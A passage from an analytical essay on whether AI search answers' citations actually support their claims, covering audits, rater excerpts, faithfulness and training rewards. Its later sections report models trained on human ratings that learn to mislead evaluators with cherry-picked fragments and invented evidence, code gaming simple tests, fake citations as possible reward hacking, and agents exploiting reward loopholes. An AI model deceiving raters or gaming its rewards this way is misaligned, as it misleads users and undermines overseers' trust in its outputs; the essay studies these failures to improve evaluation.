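The gap also depends on the share of claims that have support. The raters in the example accept six in seven supported claims and half of the unsupported ones. If they judged 100 claims of which 90 had support, they would accept about 77 of the 90 and 5 of the other 10. Apparent support would be 82%, the gap would be minus 8 points, and the false-support rate would fall to 6%, even though the raters were no more careful. Using ratings to train a model or select answers also changes the mix of claims, so a gap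 measured beforehand may not hold afterwards.

### What annotators found on the cited pages in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured actual support in four commercial products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each, including old Google searches, debate topics, essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford, and Reddit questions posted less than five minutes earlier. The 34 annotators, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing service, judged the answers against the full cited web pages.

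Annotators applied the "according to" test from AIS to each sentence of an answer. They marked each citation as giving full, partial or no support. If a sentence had several citations, they also judged whether the cited pages together supported all of it. When they found support, they copied the fewest sentences from the page that would justify their judgement.

Liu and colleagues turned these judgements into two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that have full support:

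$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}.$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that do useful work:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{partial}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{\text{partial}}$ counts citations that support part of a statement, but only if the cited pages together support all of it and no single page does. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Both citations then count towards precision.

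A statement without a citation lowers recall but doesn't change precision. Liu and colleagues required a citation for every statement about the outside world, even one as obvious as "the Pope is Catholic", whereas WebGPT's contractors could accept common knowledge without one. Their recall is therefore a strict measure of actual support.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
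|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, about half of the statements had full support, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their statement. YouChat lowers the average recall considerably; the other three products average 65%. The figures describe the four products as they were in early 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

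Annotators also had little time to read the cited pages. They spent about four minutes on each answer, including rating its fluency and usefulness and deciding which sentences needed citations. That was enough time to find a supporting sentence, but hardly enough to read several long pages in full. Annotators could label a page as both supporting and refuting a statement. That label would suit the page about the sleeping aid, but only an annotator who had read the second sentence would know to choose it. The scores therefore probably miss some cases of context loss.

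On 250 answers that three people judged, pairs of annotators agreed 82% of the time about whether a citation supported its statement. One annotator's judgment is therefore not reliable enough to detect a gap of 5 points.

### Why the less accurate products seemed more useful

Annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer was before they saw any citations. Liu and colleagues report that these ratings had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision and −0.53 with citation recall, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. They conclude that answers that seem more helpful often contain more unsupported statements or inaccurate citations.

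That conclusion needs care because the correlations evidently compare four products rather than thousands of answers. The four product averages in the table reproduce both correlations to two decimal places. If the scores were unrelated, four products would still show a correlation at least as strong as −0.53 nearly half the time, and one at least as strong as −0.96 about one time in 20. The averages also don't all cover the same questions, since NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions.

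Grouping the same ratings by type of question gives the opposite result. Across the 12 types for which Liu and colleagues publish averages, the correlation with usefulness is about +0.92 for recall and +0.74 for precision. Answers to the All Souls essay questions scored 4.38 for usefulness and 44.3% for recall, while answers to Google queries with a short answer inside a Wikipedia paragraph scored 4.62 for usefulness and 65.9% for recall. Some questions are probably easier both to answer well and to find sources for. Neither grouping shows whether people find a badly supported answer more useful than a well-supported one to the same question.

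Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between products to some copying more than others. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest in wording to the pages they cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat repeated statements from two pages about biological evolution. Both citations fully supported their sentences, but the answer missed the point of the question. YouChat wrote a relevant paragraph about society but cited nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute this trade-off between usefulness and support to the products they tested, and see no reason why a product couldn't offer both.

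Usefulness also differs from apparent support. Annotators could not see the citations, so they had no way to judge whether a source backed the answer. Their high ratings therefore don't show that excerpts or links misled them.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* had physicians assess responses to complex medical dilemmas from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality, and the study concludes that physicians should not serve as gatekeepers for such tools. This is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a check on sources. But a physician can be satisfied with sound advice that has poor references, and might still have spotted them if asked to judge the references.

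### What ten models' citations looked like in 2026

*Verified Misguidance* reports the largest recent measurement of actual support. In March and April 2026, Seo and colleagues collected answers from ten models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Their automated judge gave each of the 761,495 citations one of five labels.

| Label | What the judge found | Share of citations |
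|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim and is consistent with it | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes the claim with less certainty or a narrower scope | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page concludes the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related content, but about a different point or context | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

The headline failure rate of 30.6% counts only misattributed and fabricated citations. Seo and colleagues separate these from the rest because a reader who opens the page can't verify the claim there, whereas an amplified or contradicted claim appears on the page in some form. But this rate understates how often sources fail to support claims, since a page that states a weaker claim or the opposite one doesn't support the claim either. Counting those citations as failures raises the rate to 38.8% and leaves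 actual support at 61.2%.

A claim labeled "fabricated" may still be true, because the label describes how well the claim matches the cited page. One of xAI's Grok models wrote that YOLO, an image-recognition system, has 24 convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and cited a tutorial that gives neither number. Seo and colleagues traced both numbers to the original research paper, so the claim was correct even though the cited page didn't support it.

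The amplified citations are the closest to the sleeping aid example, but 7.1% is not an estimate of how often an excerpt would mislead a rater. A rater needs more of the page only when the excerpt leaves out the qualification, and the five labels don't record whether it did.

Failure rates ranged from 12.3% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Perplexity's ordinary Sonar model failed 34.1% of the time, and a version that reasons before answering failed 18.0%. xAI's reasoning model did no better than its non-reasoning counterpart.

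Readers can't see these differences in the answers. When asked how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains, all ten models reached the same conclusion. None of the six citations from Anthropic's models failed, while all three from GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a rater who knows the answer could approve all ten responses without learning anything about their sources.

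Seo and colleagues also scored whether each type of source suited its subject, using ratings that specialists had checked. They judged 27.1% of citations unsuitable. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a question about exercising after giving blood with a sentence that almost exactly matched a fitness app's blog. The blog supported the sentence but is a weak authority on medicine. By contrast, only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations did not match the cited page.

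Even a low failure rate affects many answers when each answer has many citations. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed, but the model averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one that failed. A rater who gives a single verdict on such an answer must decide how much one bad citation among a dozen should count.

### How far to trust the automated judge

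Seo and colleagues instructed the judge to read the entire cited page before deciding, so it had far more context than GopherCite's raters. But the download software kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, so the judge could have missed a qualification at the end of a long document.

To validate the labels, three people annotated 200 citations. The judge matched their majority verdict on 181, with a kappa of 0.858. Seo and colleagues do not specify whether the annotators read whole pages or shorter passages. If they read shorter passages, the agreement would be little evidence that the judge handles distant context correctly. The sample also deliberately over-represented rare labels, with 20 citations for each of the three labels between "supported" and "fabricated". Twenty is enough to show that the judge can usually recognise an amplified claim, but too few to estimate its error rate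 on such claims precisely.

One of the paper's own examples of a fabricated claim is doubtful. GPT-5 wrote that if "significant" illness from Covid-19 means death alone, about 99.4% of infected people did not die. It cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths. The page doesn't print the percentage, but anyone can work it out:

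$$1 - \frac{921{,}000}{146{,}600{,}000} \approx 99.4\%.$$

Seo and colleagues searched the page for "99.4%" and three phrases from the sentence, found none of them, and concluded that the model had attributed its own calculation to the agency. Under the AIS test, a reader may do simple arithmetic with the numbers in a source, so the figure should pass. GPT-5's output also included the opinion that the definition is "trivially narrow", which the page doesn't express. But a search for matching words can't show that a page fails to support a claim, for the same reason it can't show that a genuine quotation supports one.

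How the researchers extracted claims may also affect the comparison between companies. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker. If a citation applied only to the second sentence, the judge might still fault the page for not supporting the first. The judge was told to concentrate on the main claim, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The researchers list "cited_text" as the field they extracted for Anthropic's models. In Anthropic's search tool, that field holds text from the source, not the answer. If they used that field, they partly compared the page with itself, and the 12.9% failure rate for Anthropic's models is too low. Elsewhere they describe the extracted text as part of the answer, so it's unclear which text they compared with the page.

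The software failed to download the pages for 36.8% of citations, often because they were PDFs or the site blocked it. Downloads failed most often for forums and blogs, so Seo and colleagues treat all their failure rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for source suitability, since forums and blogs score badly on many subjects. It is less convincing for support, because a forum post can still support a claim. The true rate of support failures across all citations could be higher or lower than 30.6%.

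The finding that unsupported citations are common remains plausible. Even if the judge were wrong about a third of the citations it called fabricated, about 16% of all citations would still be attached to claims that their pages don't contain. The ranking of the companies is less certain.

### Checks by medical reviewers

Medical researchers have also checked chatbots' sources by hand. In *Prompt matters*, which evaluates answers about a urological condition called Peyronie's disease, two reviewers verified every source that a chatbot cited. They looked for the information in the source itself, and distinguished four outcomes:

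- The source was real and contained the information.
- The source was real but did not contain the information.
- The link led to a different source from the one named, but that page contained the information.
- The source was invented and did not contain the information.

When a citation links to a page that supports the claim but names a different source, two careful raters could disagree. A rater who reads only the linked page would mark the claim as supported, and one who looks up the named source might not. An audit therefore has to specify which source counts.

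*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, describes SourceCheckup, an earlier evaluation of whether cited sources supported the statements in medical answers. Even when models retrieved documents and gave valid links, the sources did not always fully support the statements. The article also discusses whether a source is adequate for the person's situation, given its date, its study design and the patients it covers. A trial in men over 70 might fully support a sentence about a drug and still be a poor basis for advice to a pregnant woman. This kind of adequacy is separate from both apparent and actual support, which concern only whether the source establishes the claim.

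### Why these audits do not measure the gap

The audits by Liu and colleagues, Seo and colleagues and the urology reviewers compare claims with sources. None also had raters judge the same claims from an excerpt alone, so the audits measure actual support but not apparent support. GopherCite's ratings have the opposite limitation, because its raters saw only the quotations. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* comes closest to measuring both, with subjective ratings and objective measures of citation quality, but satisfaction with an answer is not a judgement that its citations support it. A vote on Search Arena is not such a judgement either, since irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones.

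Subtracting one study's figure from another's does not give a useful estimate of the gap, because the systems, questions and rules for support all differed. Raters judged 80.0% of GopherCite's answers to Google queries plausible and supported, while Liu and colleagues found average recall of 51.5% for products from 2023. But GopherCite gave short answers with one quotation each, and the 2023 products wrote paragraphs in which many sentences had no citation.

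Liu and colleagues' data could answer part of the question. For 99.5% of the statements with full or partial support, their annotators were able to copy the supporting sentences from the page. New raters could judge the statements from those sentences alone, which would show how often a short excerpt makes people miss support that the page provides. It would show much less about false support, because statements without any support have no such excerpts, and because people chose the sentences, whereas a model quoting a page for a weak claim may select very different ones.

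A direct measurement would start with claims and the excerpts that models selected for them. One group of raters would see only the excerpts, and another would read the full pages carefully. Both groups would use the same definition of support, because a difference in instructions could otherwise look like an effect of missing context. With rates like those in the invented example, about 330 claims would be enough to estimate the false-support rate to within five percentage points, as long as the page readers made few mistakes. Reading the pages would account for most of the expense.

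### Whether the model used the page it cites

Even a rater who reads the cited page perfectly can't tell from it how the model arrived at its claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a model retrieved text to answer from. Their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. It uses "post-rationalization" to mean citing a document that merely agrees with the model's prior beliefs.

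A model that learned in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia can write this from memory and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the page played no part in the answer. Conversely, the model that misread a table of votes and declared Churchill the winner of an election may have relied entirely on its source, even though the source didn't support the claim.

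Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to detect post-rationalization and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. That figure is the top of their range, so it isn't an estimate of the typical rate for search products. We also can't add it to the failure rates in the audits, because many of the unfaithful citations may have been correct.

Raters can't tell from reading a cited page whether the model relied on it, however much of the page is shown, but a researcher can test for this by changing the page. If the page about the sleeping aid said 25 minutes instead of 40, a model that relied on it should change its answer. If the model still wrote 40 and cited the same page, its answer probably came from somewhere else, though it might also have detected the change and rejected the new figure.

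Whether the model actually used the page it cites may not matter much to someone checking a single claim, because a page that supports the claim is evidence for it either way. It matters more to a developer who wants to predict how the model will behave on other questions. A model that answers from memory can get excellent support ratings on familiar facts, because plenty of pages contain the same facts. Those ratings are little help in predicting how it will handle last week's news, which its training data doesn't cover, so it has to rely on what it retrieves.

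## What training on these ratings rewards

Developers also use ratings to train the model, so a mistake that raters make regularly can become a regular part of the model's behavior. The effect depends on what information the reward model receives, how freely the model can choose its evidence, and whether misleading evidence scores higher than the honest alternatives.

### What GopherCite's reward model could not see

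GopherCite's generator, the model that wrote the answers, received long stretches of each page, but the reward model that scored them received only the question, the answer and the quotation. Menick and colleagues built the reward model from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family as the 280-billion-parameter generator. They trained it to predict which answer a rater preferred and, as a second task, whether raters had marked an answer both plausible and supported.

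With $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $e$ for the quoted evidence, the score is a function

$$r(q, a, e).$$

The page isn't an input, so the score is the same whether the next sentence on the page supports or contradicts the quotation. For example, the claim that the sleeping aid adds 40 minutes, quoted without the sentence about age, gets the same score as if the effect had remained after the matching.

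Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not solve this, because even with unlimited data, the reward model would only learn to predict perfectly how people judge an excerpt. It might learn to mark down quotations that stop mid-sentence, but only if raters had done so.

GopherCite used this score for reranking, for reinforcement learning, and to decide when to say "I don't know". When it declined the roughly 30% of Google queries on which its answers scored lowest, raters judged more than 90% of the remaining answers plausible and supported, up from 80%. A persuasive quotation that left out a qualification could go undetected in all three uses, because none of them added information about the page.

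The generator may well have had the missing qualification in its input, but training did not reward it for taking that qualification into account unless the result was visible in the answer or the quotation.

### The argument from selection

The concern about training on excerpt ratings can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Raters accept some misleading excerpts.
2. The model can affect which excerpts raters see.
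3. Training makes the kinds of answer that raters accept more common.
4. So training can make misleading excerpts more common.

Raters sometimes miss flaws in cited answers, although nobody has measured how often. GopherCite's raters accepted an answer about Swiss watches even though its flaw was visible in the quotation. They would have been even less likely to notice a flaw that the quotation didn't show.

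The second premise holds more for some systems than for others. GopherCite's generator chose where each quotation began and ended, while Sparrow's could only use fragments that software had cut.

A system that picks the best of many candidates can influence what raters see even if the generator has learned nothing. Suppose one candidate in 50 pairs an unsupported claim with a persuasive excerpt. The chance that a set of 64 independent candidates contains at least one is

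$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 73\%.$$

The reward model will then choose it if it scores higher than the other 63.

The third premise only approximately describes what training does. GopherCite's reward came mainly from preferences between answers, and acceptance was only one influence on those preferences. The penalty for drifting from the original model also limits how much training can change it, and a reward model reproduces the raters' judgments imperfectly.

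Training favours misleading excerpts only if they score higher than the honest excerpts the model could have used instead. For the page about the sleeping aid, one candidate answer might claim a gain of 40 minutes and quote the first sentence. Another might say that the gain disappeared after matching for age, and quote both sentences. Raters who saw only these excerpts would probably accept both answers, and under GopherCite's instructions they would then prefer the one that took less reading. On a page where the supplement worked, the honest answer would be equally short, so the misleading one would have no advantage.

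### When imperfect ratings help

Inaccurate ratings can still be useful. In the earlier invented example, the sources support 70 of 100 claims. Raters accept 60 of those 70 and 15 of the 30 unsupported claims. If a developer keeps only the 75 accepted claims, 60 of them (80%) have source support, up from 70% before, even though the raters misjudged 25 of the 100 claims.

Suppose training teaches the model to choose better-looking excerpts for its unsupported claims, so that raters accept 27 of the 30. Apparent support rises from 75% to 87%, but actual support among the accepted answers falls to 60 out of 87, or about 69%, slightly lower than the share among all answers.

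The turning point follows from a short formula. If $s$ is the share of claims with source support, and raters accept a fraction $t$ of the supported claims and $u$ of the unsupported ones, then

$$\text{actual support among accepted answers} = \frac{st}{st + (1-s)u}.$$

This is higher than $s$ whenever $t$ is greater than $u$. In the example, $t$ is 60 out of 70, or about 86%, so selection helps if raters accept 25 or fewer of the 30 unsupported claims and does harm if they accept 26 or more.

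Training can also teach the model to make claims that its sources support. If sources supported 80 of the 100 claims after training, and raters accepted 69 of those and 18 of the other 20, the result would look the same to anyone who saw only the ratings.

| | Before training | More persuasive excerpts | More persuasive excerpts and better claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims that raters accept | 60 of 70 | 60 of 70 | 69 of 80 |
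| Unsupported claims that raters accept | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 20 |
| Apparent support | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| Actual support among accepted answers | 80% | 69% | 79% |

Apparent support is the same in the last two columns, but actual support differs by ten points. A developer can tell the two cases apart only by having someone read the sources.

### What GopherCite gained

Training on ratings greatly increased the share of GopherCite's answers that raters judged both plausible and supported. The figures for this share have margins of six to eight points.

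| How GopherCite produced the answer | Google queries | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| One answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of 64, before reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Best of several, after reinforcement learning | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Picking the best of 64 answers to the Google queries raised the rated figure by almost 30 points. Much of that gain is probably real. The questions were mostly simple, and a single answer often failed for an obvious reason, such as a quotation that didn't contain the fact. A reward model can learn to recognise such failures without seeing the page. But the raters in this evaluation had the same restricted view as the reward model, so more persuasive quotations would have raised the figure as much as better support. In the formula, the evaluation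 can't distinguish a rise in $s$ from a rise in $u$.

One result suggests that scores could rise while the answers get worse. On the Reddit questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning produced fewer plausible answers as the number of candidates grew, even though the reward model could choose a higher-scoring answer from each larger set. Menick and colleagues don't report that quotations became more misleading, and they didn't compare the quotations with the pages they came from.

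When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it warned that a sufficiently capable model "would cherry-pick sources it expects humans to find convincing", even when they did not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. It said there were "already signs of this happening" and pointed to the model's answers to some questions about boats. A few answers can't establish how common the behaviour was, or whether training had increased it, since an untrained model might also quote one-sided sources. OpenAI's wording also suggests a model that forms expectations about its readers, but if convincing sources get higher scores, training will favour them whether or not the model represents what people think.

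### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its mistakes harder to catch. Their main task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice.

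Wen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 with two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on this task, collected in an earlier study without a time limit. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge answers from before and after training. These evaluators could see the passage but had three minutes per question, too little time to read its several thousand words. They earned twice as much for a correct decision as for a wrong one.

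| | Task-specific reward | Chatbot Arena reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators approved answers | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last row, which corresponds to $u$ in the formula, rose by about 24 points in both cases, compared with 40 in the invented example.

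Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so the higher error rates don't reflect less effort. More than 70% of the evaluators made more errors after training with either reward, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

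The trained model's arguments contained fewer contradictions and subtler fallacies. Both versions invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. Both also picked fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and these could mislead even evaluators who looked them up. GopherCite's quotation rules would have blocked the invented evidence but not the selected fragments.

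### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from an unrealistic set-up. The reward model scored arguments about a story without access to the story, and the model being trained was given only the story's first few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86–88% did not, which would have kept the model from learning to answer those questions correctly. When they repeated the original training, each of their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

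They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and added written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the Chatbot Arena reward. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story from both models again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing story doesn't fully explain the original result.

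Their critique is limited because they reran only one of the three experiments. They also had no human evaluators, so they didn't test whether the corrected model's mistakes had become more convincing. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

The third experiment, on programming, is less open to their objection. The model was rewarded for passing a program's two simplest tests, which stood in for the quick checks people make. After training, evaluators with ten minutes per program accepted 47.9% of the incorrect ones, up from 29.6%. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. But Chandna and colleagues say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws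 accounted for most of this effect.

That version also includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check a long document against every answer. The critics object that the paper never mentioned this. The objection is fair, and it weakens the paper as evidence about RLHF in general.

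Withholding the source from the reward model is a flaw in a reading-comprehension experiment, but it weakens the experiment less as evidence about excerpt ratings, because GopherCite's published design did the same. The critics' comparison also supports the view that access to the text matters, since training succeeded with the full story and mostly failed without it. However, they changed the text available to both the generator and the reward model, whereas GopherCite's generator had access to its pages. The comparison therefore can't show the effect of restricting the reward model alone.

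### Rewards based on more of the source

Most recent work on training citation behaviour replaces human raters with a language model, which can read more text at lower cost. The studies below show what happens when the reward takes account of different amounts of source text. None of them trained the same system once with excerpts and once with full pages, so they don't isolate the value of the extra text.

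Some rewards don't use any source text. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model with a reward for producing citations, and the number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. One case name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a memorised pattern. Every case name passed a check of its form. The researchers say the names would have to be looked up in a database before anyone could call them invented.

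In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. Post-trained models, whose training includes learning from preferences, cited more, so the preference model scored their answers higher 86% of the time. These models also invented far more citations than the base models (56.7% against 4.8%). Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". A model that simply follows instructions would also supply references when asked, and the study can't show that the reward caused the inventions because it did not vary the reward during training.

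Rewarding correct answers doesn't fix the citations either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared two search agents, trained to give verifiably correct answers, with the models they started from. It measured how often each attached a citation to something it had not taken from the cited passage. The changes in this rate ranged from a 1.6-point decrease to a 4.3-point increase, in percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points. The reward did not depend on which passage the agent cited, so it did not favor accurate citations.

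*SelfCite* (2025) rewards citations according to how much the answer depends on the cited text. Software removes that text from the model's input and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. This needs no human ratings and favours citations to text that the model used, but it doesn't test whether the source supports the claim. Removing the first sentence about the sleeping aid would make "40 minutes" much less likely, so the citation would score well even though the page undermines the claim.

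A judge that reads the cited text can check whether it supports a claim. The research agent *DR Tulu* (2025) is trained with a reward in which a judge compares each claim with the snippets it cites. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge classifies it as not needing one. The snippets are search results, not whole pages, so this reward, like GopherCite's, can't account for a qualification that lies outside them.

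Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used more of each page. They trained search agents on questions that require several linked facts, and broke each question into about ten statements for a judge to check. A statement counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, the cited web content fully supports it, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. The judge sees whatever the agent gathered from the cited pages, including search snippets, keyword matches and up to the first 10,000 characters of pages it opened. With $R_o$ equal to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_r$ for the share of statements that count, scaled by the best attempt at the same question, the reward is

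$$R = 0.7\,R_o + 0.3\,R_o R_r.$$

On questions that all versions could answer within the usual limits, the larger agent's answers initially had 6.2 supported statements per question. Training on correct answers alone reduced this to 5.3, while the combined reward raised it to 6.6. With the combined reward, the agent also cited more pages (4.3, compared with 3.5 after training on correct answers alone). On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, the combined reward brought accuracy to 24.8% with a generous limit on text, compared with 18.9%. The accuracy gain is the stronger evidence, because a judge similar to the one used in training counted the supported statements. In a manual check of 164 judgements, that judge was right 95.1% of the time, but the judgements all came from ten searches by an agent that had not yet trained on this reward.

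Zhang and colleagues also had to close loopholes. They counted at most 20 cited pages per answer, to stop the agent from raising its score by citing huge numbers of pages. When they dropped the requirement that statements connect to the final answer, the agent learned to satisfy each statement separately with facts about unrelated things, and the smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. It fell further, to 13.3%, when wrong final answers could also earn credit for supported statements.

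Checking against the retrieved text can create a different problem. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that a checker found supported by the retrieved passages. If the model copies a share $\rho$ of its sentences, and the checker accepts a fraction $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of those the model writes itself, the reward is

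$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

In one set of human labels, 1.9% of sentences copied from sources lacked support, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. At those rates, a model that switched from copying nothing to copying everything would raise its score from about 88% to about 98% without becoming more reliable when it writes its own sentences.

In practice, training raised the share of copied text in one model's answers from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened the average answer from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the score for containing the right answer fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like those used in GopherCite and WebGPT, kept copying at its old level but more than doubled how often the model declined to answer. With a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

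Pham and colleagues' remedy credits each sentence separately, and only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median effect was 38% fewer errors among sentences the models wrote themselves and 46% more supported sentences of this kind, according to checkers not used in training. Two language models compared whole answers and rated the new ones about as good overall as the original model's.

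Even a checker with the whole page can pass a misleading answer. If a model copies "Participants who took the supplement slept 40 minutes longer" into its answer and adds nothing else, the page supports that sentence, but the answer will still mislead a reader who wants to know whether the supplement works. To catch this, the checker has to consider what the answer leaves out as well as whether the source supports each sentence.

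## Ways to let raters judge more than the excerpt

Showing raters the text around a quotation is the easiest way to let them notice what the quotation leaves out. But it won't reveal evidence on other pages, make a hurried rater read carefully, or teach raters the subject. Opposing quotations, AI assistants and automated judges address some of those problems, though each can introduce its own mistakes.

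### Showing more of the page

Software that checks whether a quotation exists has to find it on the page, so it can also show the rater the surrounding paragraph with the quotation highlighted. This adds little work beyond the rater's reading time. Software should also set where the displayed text ends, as it did for Sparrow.

The position of the extra text matters as well as its length. Suppose a qualification comes $k$ sentences after the quoted one. A display that always includes the next $k$ sentences will show it. But retrieval software often cuts pages into blocks before anyone has chosen a quotation. If a block has $w$ sentences and the quoted sentence is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that the block omits the qualification is

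$$\frac{k}{w} \quad \text{for } k \le w.$$

A block of ten sentences omits the next sentence one time in ten, and a sentence five places later half the time.

A protocol can also require raters to visit the page. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, built an interface that makes this easier. When a judge clicked on a quotation, the interface scrolled the source to the quoted words and highlighted them. Raters still have to read the page, and a protocol could encourage this by asking them to copy the sentence there that counts most against the claim, or to state that there isn't one.

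Developers can detect inattentive raters by planting tasks with known answers. In about a tenth of Parrish and colleagues' tasks, the wrong answer came with an argument or quotations from an unrelated question, so anyone reading should have rejected it. The researchers barred workers who got fewer than 60% of these tasks right after at least five attempts, which removed 6.2% of workers. For citations, a developer could plant quotations that the next sentence on the page plainly reverses. A rater who keeps approving them probably isn't reading the page.

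*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti et al., 2019) measured how much accuracy people lose when they see less of a text. The questions came from two collections of English exams for Chinese students, 100 from each. One collection has questions about articles and stories, with four possible answers each, and the other has questions about dialogues, with three. Five people answered each question.

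| What people saw | Correct, articles and stories | Correct, dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| The opening sentences | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Sentences that a person chose for the question | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences that software chose to support each answer (best method) | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| The whole text | 82.3% | 93.0% |

People who read only the software's selections, about a fifth of the sentences, did much better than people who read only the opening. But they still gave about nine more wrong answers per 100 questions than people who read everything, even though the full texts averaged only 12 to 18 sentences. The loss could be larger on a long web page, where more of the relevant text may lie outside the selection. It could also be smaller for ordinary citations, because these were exam questions, whose wrong answers are written to be tempting.

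### Sending a random sample to closer audit

Reading every page carefully may be too expensive, but a developer can have careful readers check a random sample. Raters judge all the claims from excerpts, and software then picks some of the accepted claims and some of the rejected ones for people who read the full pages. If $a$ is the share of claims that raters accept, $f$ is the false-support rate in the audited sample and $g$ is the share of audited rejections that turn out to have source support, actual support is

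$$s = a(1-f) + (1-a)g.$$

In the invented example of 100 claims, raters accept 75%, and 20% of those lack support. The sources support 40% of the claims that raters reject. The formula correctly gives the share of supported claims as $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.70$. An audit of only the accepted claims would miss the second term, the supported claims that raters rejected.

Suppose there are 10,000 claims, and an excerpt takes one minute to judge and a page takes five. Reading every page would take about 830 hours. Judging every excerpt and auditing 300 accepted and 300 rejected claims would take about 220 hours and, at the rates in the example, would estimate the share of claims actually supported to within about four percentage points. These times are illustrative, but the number of audits needed for a given precision depends very little on the total number of claims, so auditing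 takes a smaller share of the time as a project grows.

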